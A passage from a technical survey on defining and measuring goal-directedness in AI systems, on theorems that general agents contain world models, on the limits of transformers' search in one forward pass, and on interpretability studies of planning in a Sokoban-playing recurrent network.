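Here *s*ₜ is the information available at decision *t*, *a*ₜ is the action the system takes, and *k*ₜ is the number of actions it could have taken. The model *m* predicts the action, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

The models must cover agents of every skill level, because an agent can have a goal and pursue it badly. For each achievable average utility, the method takes the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, the model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The method then uses whichever model predicts the system best.

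In the example that MacDermott and colleagues give, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that action a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of its predictions is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess between two directions gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that walks at random scores 0. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well. The researchers note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

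Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, but it does change the result of an older method of modelling the mouse's behaviour. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the average logarithm of that method's predictions improves from −0.13 to −0.018 when the value is doubled, even though the mouse behaves the same way. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system always scores zero for a goal its actions can't affect.

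The measure gives sensible results for several of the earlier cases. A bottle cap can do only one thing, so its highest possible score is ln 1 = 0. A reliable thermostat chooses between on and off, and can score 0.69 per decision, as the mouse does. In the maze with ten junctions, a walker who always takes the correct turn scores 10 × 0.69 = 6.9, which is Yudkowsky's 10 bits in different units. The table and A* score the same because they make the same moves.

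A long task therefore allows a higher score than a short one, so scores from different tasks can't be compared directly. The score also depends on which goals researchers consider. When they don't know a system's goal, they can test a family of utility functions and use the one that best predicts the system's behavior. The problem of trivial targets recurs if that family includes a function that rewards exactly the actions the system takes, because any fully predictable system then gets the maximum score.

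### Frames of reference and language models

All of these tests require an observer to decide, before measuring anything, where the system ends, what its goal might be and what to compare it with. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable because any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. The maze table, for example, never adapts to new controls when considered alone, but it does adapt if the frame includes the training process.

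The question of whether a network is an agent has no single answer until someone specifies the system, the possible goals and the comparison. Two researchers who agree on these should get the same result, so agency can depend on the frame without being a matter of taste. A claim that general capability requires agency is also incomplete until it specifies these three things.

The choice of frame is especially important for a language model because the same weights can continue a story, answer a question, or operate a computer for hours when a program feeds the results of each action back to the model. A single forward pass shows little sign of optimization under Flint's test. For the model and computer together, the test would be whether they still finish a piece of software after someone deletes some of its files partway through.

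In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a given goal. They used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then compared this with its performance on tasks that combined the subtasks. Suppose a model succeeds at each of two independent steps 90% of the time. It should complete both about 81% of the time, so a rate of only 60% suggests that it isn't making full use of its abilities. They found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed.

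This measure separates goal-directedness from skill, whereas MEG scores a clumsy mouse lower than a skilful one even if both try equally hard. However, the measure compares a model's results with estimates of its abilities, so any error in those estimates carries over into the result. It also gives no direct evidence of search. A model could fall short because it didn't plan, because it lost track of an instruction, or because the steps were harder in combination than separately.

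### Definitions by mechanism and by behaviour

Filan wanted a definition that researchers could apply to a program without running it, since they may want to know whether the program optimizes before they let it act. A test based only on observed behaviour can't do this, nor can it distinguish two systems that have behaved identically so far. In the maze where every door is red, for example, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" get the same MEG score. Researchers who could read the mechanism might predict what the system would do if someone painted the doors blue.

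Researchers still mostly lack such a definition for neural networks. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition that refers to a system's workings and avoids his counterexamples. The definition by Hubinger and colleagues refers to internal structure, but it requires an explicitly represented objective and a space of options. A network spreads its computation over many activations, so researchers may disagree about whether some pattern among them represents an option.

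Definitions based on behaviour can be applied even when nobody can read the activations, and they allow comparisons between systems that work in different ways. They also cover controllers that steer towards a result without considering alternatives, which a definition based on search would miss however dangerous the result was. They also let researchers measure how much difference a mechanism makes. If researchers found a small search procedure inside a chess network, they would still have to switch it off and count how many moves changed to learn how much of the network's skill depended on it.

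## Whether a general agent must contain a model of its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain accurate information about how its environment works. Their theorem relies only on how well the agent performs, so it applies to any design and training method. A planner needs a world model, so the theorem supports part of the case for learned planning, but it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

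### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can always see which state it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can reach every state from every other. Anyone who knows these transition probabilities can predict the results of any course of action. Richens and colleagues therefore define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with limited error.

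The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth is the number of subgoals it contains. A goal can also include alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent is a policy that takes the goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has a failure rate of δ up to depth *n* if, on every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent succeeds 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

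From such a policy alone, one can calculate an estimate *P̂* of any transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001, so a hundredfold increase in depth cuts it tenfold. With δ = 0.9, the bounds are three times as large. An agent that keeps to its failure rate on very long goals must therefore contain accurate information, even if it falls far short of the best agent. Rare events are an exception. If *P* is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than *P* itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

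### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7. An outsider who doesn't know this number can work it out by giving the robot either-or goals. The robot chooses which arm to raise first. If it raises the left, the door must open at most *k* times in the next ten pushes, and if it raises the right, the door must open more than *k* times. Raising an arm has no effect on the door, but it commits the robot to one option.

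After each push, the robot returns to the door and tries again. It has no deadline and can always get back, so its chance of success depends only on *k* and on how easily the door opens.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right arm |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left arm |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

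The outsider starts at *k* = 0 and raises it one step at a time. A perfect agent switches from right to left at *k* = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. The switch always comes at the median number of successes, which differs from the average by at most one, so more pushes give a finer estimate. Each push adds two subgoals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the outcome, so deeper goals allow more pushes and a more accurate estimate.

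An imperfect agent can switch too early or too late, but only slightly. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse option only if that option's chance is at least half the better one's. It could raise its left arm at *k* = 6, where the chances are 35% and 65%, or its right arm at *k* = 7. At 5 and 8 it has to choose correctly, so the switch comes at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate falls between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating the test for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

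### The experiment and the case of immediate goals

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. At a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Agents at every level of experience failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model.

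However, these agents were model-based, according to the paper's appendix. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used those estimates to calculate its choices. The experiment therefore tested whether the procedure could recover a model the researchers had built into the agents, not whether an agent trained without a model would develop one.

A second theorem deals with agents that pursue only outcomes at the next step. Even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability, because it only has to know which action gives the best chance. If two ways of pushing a door are equally likely to work, either is a perfect choice, so an observer who sees the choice can't tell whether both work 20% or 90% of the time.

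### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby had made a similar claim in the title of a 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady while conditions change. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises the theorem, the best regulators minimise the entropy, or unpredictability, of the outcome. The simplest of these respond to each state of the system with one fixed action. Conant and Ashby counted this mapping from states to actions as a model.

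*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) objects that the proof covers only those good regulators that have no unnecessary complexity. Richens and colleagues add that the mapping may assign the same action to every state. For example, a regulator keeping rain out of a barrel can leave the lid shut in all weather. No regulator could be simpler or more successful, but nobody could use it to forecast rain. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* proves a repaired version that covers every good regulator, but it allows the model to be trivial.

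The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because its goals have several steps. A robot that always raised its left arm would fail most of the either-or goals with low values of *k*. Nayebi (2026) likewise notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails once a task requires several coordinated steps.

### Objections and extensions

The theorem requires a single bound on the agent's failure rate to hold for every goal up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent chooses deterministically from the current state and goal, it will exceed any bound below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to complete each subgoal has only about 5% of the best agent's chance of completing 300 in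 a row. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the world model of such an agent becomes ever more accurate as goals get deeper.

Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time instead. If the agent does well on goals that isolate a transition, the error in its estimate of that transition must be no more than a term that shrinks like 1/*n* plus a term proportional to δ. The agent may be completely wrong about the rest of its world. An agent that buys things online, for example, needs to know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but not what is on pages it never uses. This picture of a general agent is more realistic, but it weakens the conclusion, because the agent only needs a model of the parts of its world that its goals depend on.

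Nayebi's version requires good performance only on average over the test goals and allows the agent to randomize its choices. He also considers agents that see only part of their environment. Different hidden worlds can then produce the same observations, so nobody can recover the true transition probabilities from the agent's choices. He proves instead that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that require clearly different predictions.

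Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, does recover the true probabilities. The apparent contradiction arises because the goals in his paper refer to the real states of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. He notes that the result fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes.

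All these results depend on the agent having many goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that a policy optimal for a single reward function gives an observer *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is here the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For the environment in the experiment, that is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, while a full model consists of 2,000 probabilities. An agent with a single goal could therefore perform perfectly with very little information about its world.

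### A table that passes the test

Richens and colleagues' paper is titled *General agents need world models* in the conference record, but "contain" is more accurate than "need". They acknowledge proving only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The maze table from earlier is a simple example. If its entry for reaching the next cell north isn't "north", there must be a wall between the two cells. A reader could draw the whole maze from the table this way, but the walker who follows the table never does so.

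The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything said so far. He used it to argue that intelligent behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. A similar table could list an action for every goal and history in Richens and colleagues' environment. It would meet the theorem's conditions, and someone could use the either-or goals to recover an accurate model from it, even though it would only look up entries.

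Nobody could build such a table for a truly general agent. Even a world with two states and two actions has four state-action combinations at each step, and so 4⁵ = 1,024 possible five-step sequences. A goal can accept any set of these sequences, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ goals. That number has 309 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so more memory would hardly help.

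But the theorem requires success only at the small set of either-or goals used in its proof. Nayebi puts their number at roughly *n* × |*A*| × |*S*|² for |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, where *n* is the number of attempts. With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts, there are 100,000 goals. For each goal, the agent makes one choice between two first moves. After that, it only has to keep returning to one state and repeating one action, for which 400 stored moves are enough. A table of all these choices and moves would fit in 13 kilobytes. An agent that is competent only at these goals must therefore contain a world model, but the agent could easily be a table.

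### From compression to planning

The argument from size works only for an agent that handles far more goals than it could list. Such an agent must calculate most of its answers from something more compact, and a set of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. With 2,000 stored probabilities, an agent in the 20-state environment could answer the either-or goals for any number of attempts *n*. It would choose "more than *k*" whenever *k* is below the whole-number part of *P*(*n* + 1), which is the median. This agent would literally store a world model, but it would answer by applying a formula to the model, without working through any sequence of events.

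Cifuentes observes that the goals in these proofs require very little planning. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent that makes the right first choice can then move at random and still do as well as possible. They test only whether the agent knows the size of one probability. Long sequences of subgoals don't necessarily require planning, since an agent with 400 stored moves can visit the 20 states in any order by heading for one at a time.

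Planning becomes more useful when goals have deadlines or when an early step can spoil a later one, as with the household robot that cooks the last eggs. Even then, learned rules that each cover many cases might be enough. According to the forum post *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, planning requires a world model, a goal inside the agent, and a mechanism that runs the model repeatedly while the agent searches for good actions. The 2025 theorem does not show that an agent has such a goal or mechanism.

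An agent that accepts a vast range of goals and achieves nearly all of them already comes close to general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense, so the size argument's premise nearly includes that conclusion. The argument doesn't show that the agent searches in Vendrov's sense, which means comparing many candidates.

The theorem also assumes that the environment never changes, which removes one of the main advantages of planning. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* considers more broadly whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world must be built like an agent. A comment on that post discusses a program that takes control of something through a software flaw. The program succeeds only until someone fixes the flaw, while an agent that has a world model and can plan could look for another. No theorem yet shows that success under such changes requires planning. A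 network's ability to work out a response also depends on how much computation it can do before each action.

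## How much search a network can do in one pass

In a transformer, each word or symbol of the input has its own position, and an operation called attention lets every position copy information from others. Each layer does this once, using the previous layer's output. A result can therefore feed only into later layers, so a network with 50 layers can't carry out 100 steps in a row if each step needs the result of the one before.

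A network can shorten some long calculations by doing more of the work in parallel. Suppose a corridor winds through a maze for 64 steps and the network has to find where it ends. Advancing one cell per layer would take 64 layers. The network can instead store, for every cell, which cell comes next. In the following layer, it looks up what is stored for that next cell, which gives the cell two steps ahead. The distance doubles with each further layer, so six doublings cover all 64 steps.

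### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Even with such tricks, a network's depth limits what it can compute in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that shallow parallel circuits can solve. Each unit in these circuits counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. A longer input may need more units, but the longest chain of units from input to output stays the same length.

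The proof assumes that the network stores each number with about log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to networks with far higher precision than is practical. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers that answer without written steps place them inside TC⁰.

Solving systems of linear equations probably lies outside TC⁰, and so does deciding whether a route exists between two points in a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. The doubling trick doesn't remove this limit. It needs one more layer each time the longest route doubles, so with any fixed number of layers it fails once routes get long enough.

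These limits are only probable because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these problems represent. The result for directed graphs holds if TC⁰ differs from NL, a class whose hardest problems include finding such routes. The result for linear equations holds if TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ differs from both, but if TC⁰ equals P, neither limit exists.

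Merrill and Sabharwal's list also includes planning in a very general form, where each action requires some facts to be true and changes others. The limit here doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, because planning of this kind is as hard as any problem in a class that mathematicians have proved larger than TC⁰. But the difficulty isn't unique to transformers, since no known program solves all such problems in polynomial time. Plans can also be exponentially long, as in the Tower of Hanoi, where moving 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves.

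### What written steps add

Each step a model writes out gives it another forward pass through its full depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. The middle column below gives the approximate number of steps for an input of 1,000 symbols.

| Written steps | For *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
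| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | 10 | At most slightly more, and still not routes in directed graphs |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Tracking any machine that has a finite number of states |
| About *n*² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists in a directed graph |
| Any polynomial number | – | Exactly the problems in P |

The gain in the third row depends on a further conjecture, that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that includes the problem of tracking such machines. The positive results also assume a slightly modified transformer, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training would produce them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

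### Worst cases and typical cases

These limits apply to perfect performance on arbitrarily long inputs. In a maze with 100 cells, the shortest route between two cells is at most 99 steps. Starting from one step, seven doublings reach 128, so an ordinary number of layers could be enough. A network that fails on some mazes may also solve nearly all the mazes it is given, especially if most routes are short.

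*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this second point precise by defining a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. A task that no shallow circuit can solve perfectly can still have a ceiling close to 100%, but other tasks have a ceiling no better than guessing.

Their main example of the latter kind uses 60 particular ways of rearranging five objects. The network reads a list of rearrangements and must name the one rearrangement with the same overall effect, so a random guess is right one time in 60. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each item solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers erased that written record, accuracy fell to chance. Networks trained without written steps did well only on short lists, though more layers let them handle longer ones.

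Nobody knows the ceiling for most useful tasks, including the mathematics benchmarks He and colleagues used. The theory therefore can't predict how well a model will plan in one pass on the problems people typically give it.

### Finding paths in trees

Experiments with small transformers show which search procedures training finds. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a network with six layers and 1.2 million weights to find paths through trees of 16 nodes, in which each node had at most two branches. The network read a shuffled list of the tree's connections, followed by the root and a goal at the end of a branch, and had to give the path between them. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

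The network works backwards from the goal. Its first layer joins the two ends of each connection into a single record. Each later layer finds the parent of the node it has reached, so the network can trace a path back through five connections in one pass. The researchers tested this by replacing a layer's attention output with the output from a different tree that had the same node at that distance above the goal. If this explanation was right, the swap should not hurt performance, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

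For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions whose symbols it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins those that overlap. Replacing the stored paths had almost no effect when the goal was within five steps but a significant effect beyond that. The network also has a fallback heuristic that favours branches that don't end at the next node.

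This is look-ahead, since the network computes the route before it outputs the first step. But every node in a tree has only one parent, so climbing from the goal never requires choosing between alternatives. The main procedure is therefore not a search by Vendrov's definition, which requires comparing many candidates.

### Searching graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) used graphs in which a node can have several parents as well as several children. The network had to name the next node on a route to the goal. Most randomly generated graphs required looking only one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers therefore built a balanced set of graphs in which every look-ahead distance was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. A six-layer network trained on 883 million such examples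 was almost perfect on new graphs with up to 41 nodes.

Saparov and colleagues traced the network's calculations on 2,000 inputs and found that it stores, for each node, a set of other nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges sets that connect, so if node 1 can reach node 3 and node 3 can reach node 5, the merged set records that node 1 can reach node 5. The sets' reach can double at every layer, as in the corridor example, and the network extends the sets for all nodes at once. It can then choose a next step from which the goal is reachable. This is closer to search in Vendrov's sense because the network explores many branches, though in parallel.

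However, the network did not learn a completely general version. When trained on look-ahead distances of up to 12, it also handled distances of 13 and 14 but no longer ones. Its merges often did not use the largest sets available, because training did not require it.

Learning also became less reliable as the graphs grew. For networks with eight layers and a fixed amount of training, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) puts the success rate at under 20% on graphs with more than 40 nodes. Eight layers are more than enough for doubling on graphs of that size, so the difficulty was learning the procedure rather than fitting it into the network. Larger networks did not solve the problem, and on graphs of up to 31 nodes, Saparov and colleagues found no clear relation between a network's size and the amount of training it needed.

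The researchers also let the network write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then goes back to try another. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tested, but learning still became harder as graphs grew. They concluded that standard training is unlikely to give future transformers a robust ability to search. This conclusion extrapolates a long way from networks that had as few as 16 numbers at each position, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger models or a better order of training examples might change the result.

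*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives some support to the idea that the training examples matter. It proves that a two-layer transformer can learn to write out depth-first search and apply it to new graphs if the training data is suitably designed. More layers let a transformer look ahead before each written step. The paper constructs a network with *k* layers, for *k* of at least 3, that looks 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, or 9 steps with six layers and 513 with twelve.

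### The star graph

Training can also fail on a problem with a very simple solution. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a star graph, which has several separate arms leading out from a centre. Suppose the centre is node 1 and the arms are

1 → 8 → 3 → 5

1 → 6 → 9 → 2

1 → 4 → 7 → 10

The network receives the individual connections in random order and has to write the path from 1 to 2, which is 1, 6, 9, 2. Working backwards makes this easy, because only 9 leads to 2, only 6 leads to 9, and only 1 leads to 6.

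During training, a language model predicts each piece of text from the correct text before it. When the network has to predict the node after 6, it has already been given the 6, so it can find the only connection that starts there and answer 9 without looking at the goal. It can find the final 2 in the same way. Only the choice between 8, 6 and 4 requires knowing where the arms end.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once a network has learned the shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to work backwards. Only the error on the first choice can still do that, and it gives almost no guidance. To make that choice, the network has to combine several look-ups, and if any of them is wrong, the choice is no better than a guess. With ten possible operations for each of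 five look-ups, there would be 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, and only one would work. The hash-function game had a similar problem, because learning half of the function didn't help the player.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that once a model has learned the shortcut perfectly, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity. Learning parity means learning to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, which is hard because changing any single bit reverses the answer.

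Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, and a different kind of network called Mamba, on 200,000 star graphs until the networks made no errors on the training examples. On new graphs of the same shape, with *d* arms, the networks found the right path about one time in *d*, as if they were picking an arm at random. When given a random first node, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

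The same networks learned the task easily when they had to write the path in reverse, which turns every step into a single look-up. Another method hid the correct path during training so that the networks could no longer use the shortcut. On some of the easier graphs, they then learned to choose the right arm without writing anything first, but on most graphs they could not fit even the training examples. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports more success with an added objective, predicting the order in which later pieces of text will appear. Networks trained with this objective reached perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms of length five, where ordinary training performed poorly.

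Next-token training can fail to produce planning, as it does on the star graph, but it doesn't always fail. Brinkmann and colleagues also trained their network to predict the next node, and it learned to look ahead. This is probably because trees keep branching. Knowing the correct path so far doesn't reveal the next turn, so the network has to use the goal throughout, and it can learn from the easier turns close to the goal. In a star graph, the only choice comes at the start, when the goal is farthest away.

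### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Training can also build a procedure that improves a guess step by step. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) gave transformers a series of examples that followed a linear rule, then a new input to apply the rule to. Every task used a different rule, so the network couldn't store the answer in its weights and had to infer the rule from the examples.

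The examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) follow the rule *y* = 3*x*, and the new input is 4. Gradient descent starts with a guess *w* for the multiplier, say 0, and adjusts it to reduce the average squared error on the examples. With a step size η of 0.2, the first step raises *w* to 1.5 and the second raises it to 2.25. The prediction for the new input rises from 0 to 6 and then to 9, toward the correct answer of 12.

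A simplified attention layer can carry out the first step exactly. Starting from zero, one step of gradient descent on *N* examples (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) gives the prediction

(η/*N*) Σᵢ *yᵢ* (*xᵢ* · *x*)

for a new input *x*. Attention can calculate this by comparing the new input with each example and adding up the examples' answers in proportion to the match. Here that gives 0.1 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 6.

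When von Oswald and colleagues trained a network with one such layer, its weights closely matched the ones they had worked out by hand, except in scale. Averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged, which would be unlikely if the two sets implemented different methods. Networks with five layers did better than five steps of plain gradient descent and closely matched an improved form that also transforms the inputs. The match was weaker with standard attention, and the experiments covered only small networks and simple prediction tasks. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) hypothesizes that training on next-token prediction also builds this kind of optimizer, but neither paper shows that large language models generally learn from examples this way.

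Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues' term for learned optimizers. The term fits in one sense, because the networks learned in training to move through possible rules towards one with a lower error. But they don't plan. Their options are rules for predicting *y*, not actions, and they don't predict the results of different actions. They can fit different rules to different examples, but they can't be given a new goal, such as making *y* as large as possible. A planner could use the same method to learn what its actions do, but it would still have to choose between them.

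It also isn't clear that the network explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues require, because a layer can apply the formula for reducing the squared error without calculating the error. By Vendrov's definition, the network does very little search, since each layer produces one improved guess and has no alternatives to compare.

### Using the same layers again

A layer trained to perform one step of gradient descent can be reused for further steps. Von Oswald and colleagues took such a layer, reduced its step size slightly and applied it repeatedly. The error kept falling, as it did with ordinary gradient descent. They also trained networks that used the same layer twice, and these matched two steps of an improved version of gradient descent.

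Networks that reuse layers are called recurrent. Researchers have also applied them to mazes and Sudoku, where repeating a simple step can achieve a lot. In a maze without loops, for example, a network could close off every dead end one cell at a time until only the route remains. A dead end 60 cells long takes 60 repetitions, but a recurrent network needs only one copy of the step and can run for longer on larger mazes. In Sudoku, the repeated step could be to cross out digits that already appear in a cell's row, column or box, and fill in any cell with only one digit left.

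Neither procedure compares alternative routes or solutions, so success at these puzzles doesn't prove that a recurrent network searches in Vendrov's sense. Solving harder Sudoku puzzles would be stronger evidence, because they may require guessing a digit and going back if it leads to a contradiction. Recurrence also escapes the theoretical limit only if the number of repetitions grows with the problem, since a fixed number of repetitions is still a fixed depth.

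### Searches too large for the input

The graph experiments make parallel search easier by listing every node in the input, which gives the network a place to store information about each one. Most planning problems don't come with such a list. In chess, with about 30 legal moves in each position, the next four moves, counting both players, can be played in about 30⁴ = 810,000 ways. A network with enough layers could still examine a few lines of play to that depth, but it would need good heuristics to choose them.

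On the narrow reading of "within the model", a single pass can contain a search if the map is small enough or the heuristics leave few options to examine. If the standard conjectures hold, no fixed number of layers can correctly search graphs of every size. Some searches would fit in the network, but training doesn't find them, as with the star graph. Researchers have to examine a particular network's activations to tell whether it has learned to search, as they have done with a recurrent network that plays Sokoban.

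## A Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, because there are walls where the player would have to stand to push it out. One careless push can therefore make the level unsolvable, so it helps a great deal to work out a route for every box before moving any of them.

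Researchers have reverse-engineered a Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan without a built-in planner. Their work probably gives the most detailed account so far of learned planning in a neural network.

### Signs of planning in its behaviour

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained the original network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10×10 board. They used model-free reinforcement learning, meaning they didn't give the network a world model or train it to predict the results of its moves. The network received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and a small amount for every step.

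The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move, so every move gets nine layers of computation. It is recurrent, meaning that its activations carry over from one run to the next and from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board, and the network updates each number mainly from the numbers on nearby squares.

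After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Another network, with a built-in way of simulating future moves, solved 84%. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, performance fell by only 3.5%. They also made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more computation but no new information. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, whereas a stored table of moves would gain nothing from the delay.

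Hand-written search still solved more of the hardest levels. A version of the network with nine separate layers solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94% but took 10 hours.

### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) noted that complex heuristics might produce the same behaviour. They trained a network of the same design and counted it as a planner only if it formed plans, it evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influenced its moves.

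The researchers suspected that the network stored its plan as a map. For each square, they trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto the square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. A probe given only the 32 activations for one square predicted both far better than a probe given the board. Adding the activations for the eight surrounding squares helped very little, so the network keeps its plan for each square at that square's position. Probes trained to predict what happens at a particular future step, such as the player's move five steps from now, did only slightly better than probes given the board.

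The evidence that the network evaluates plans comes mainly from changes in the decoded map. In one level, the map first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box and target. The map soon showed a longer route that left the corridor open. Bush and colleagues also altered some boards partway through a level. In all five examples where a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in only three of five examples. Because the researchers selected these examples, the results don't show how often the network corrects a bad plan.

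A more systematic test used levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box and target at the far end. With a corridor of length 2, the network solved at least half the levels without extra steps. It needed two extra steps to solve that many at length 10, and three at length 14. One would expect this if a path has to spread back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

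Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan controls the moves, using 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the shorter one. They edited its activations to represent "never" on squares along the short route and the appropriate direction of movement at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions in activation space.

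| Layer edited | Player takes long path | Same, random edit | Box takes long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random edits varied widely, but the probe-based edits did much better in every layer. The probe-based edits also changed the decoded plan, which suggests that the network took the long route because it had formed a different plan.

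### Walking in circles to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and could read more than 90% of box movements from its activations 50 steps in advance. Giving the network six extra steps of computation at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with this extra computation, the network without it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

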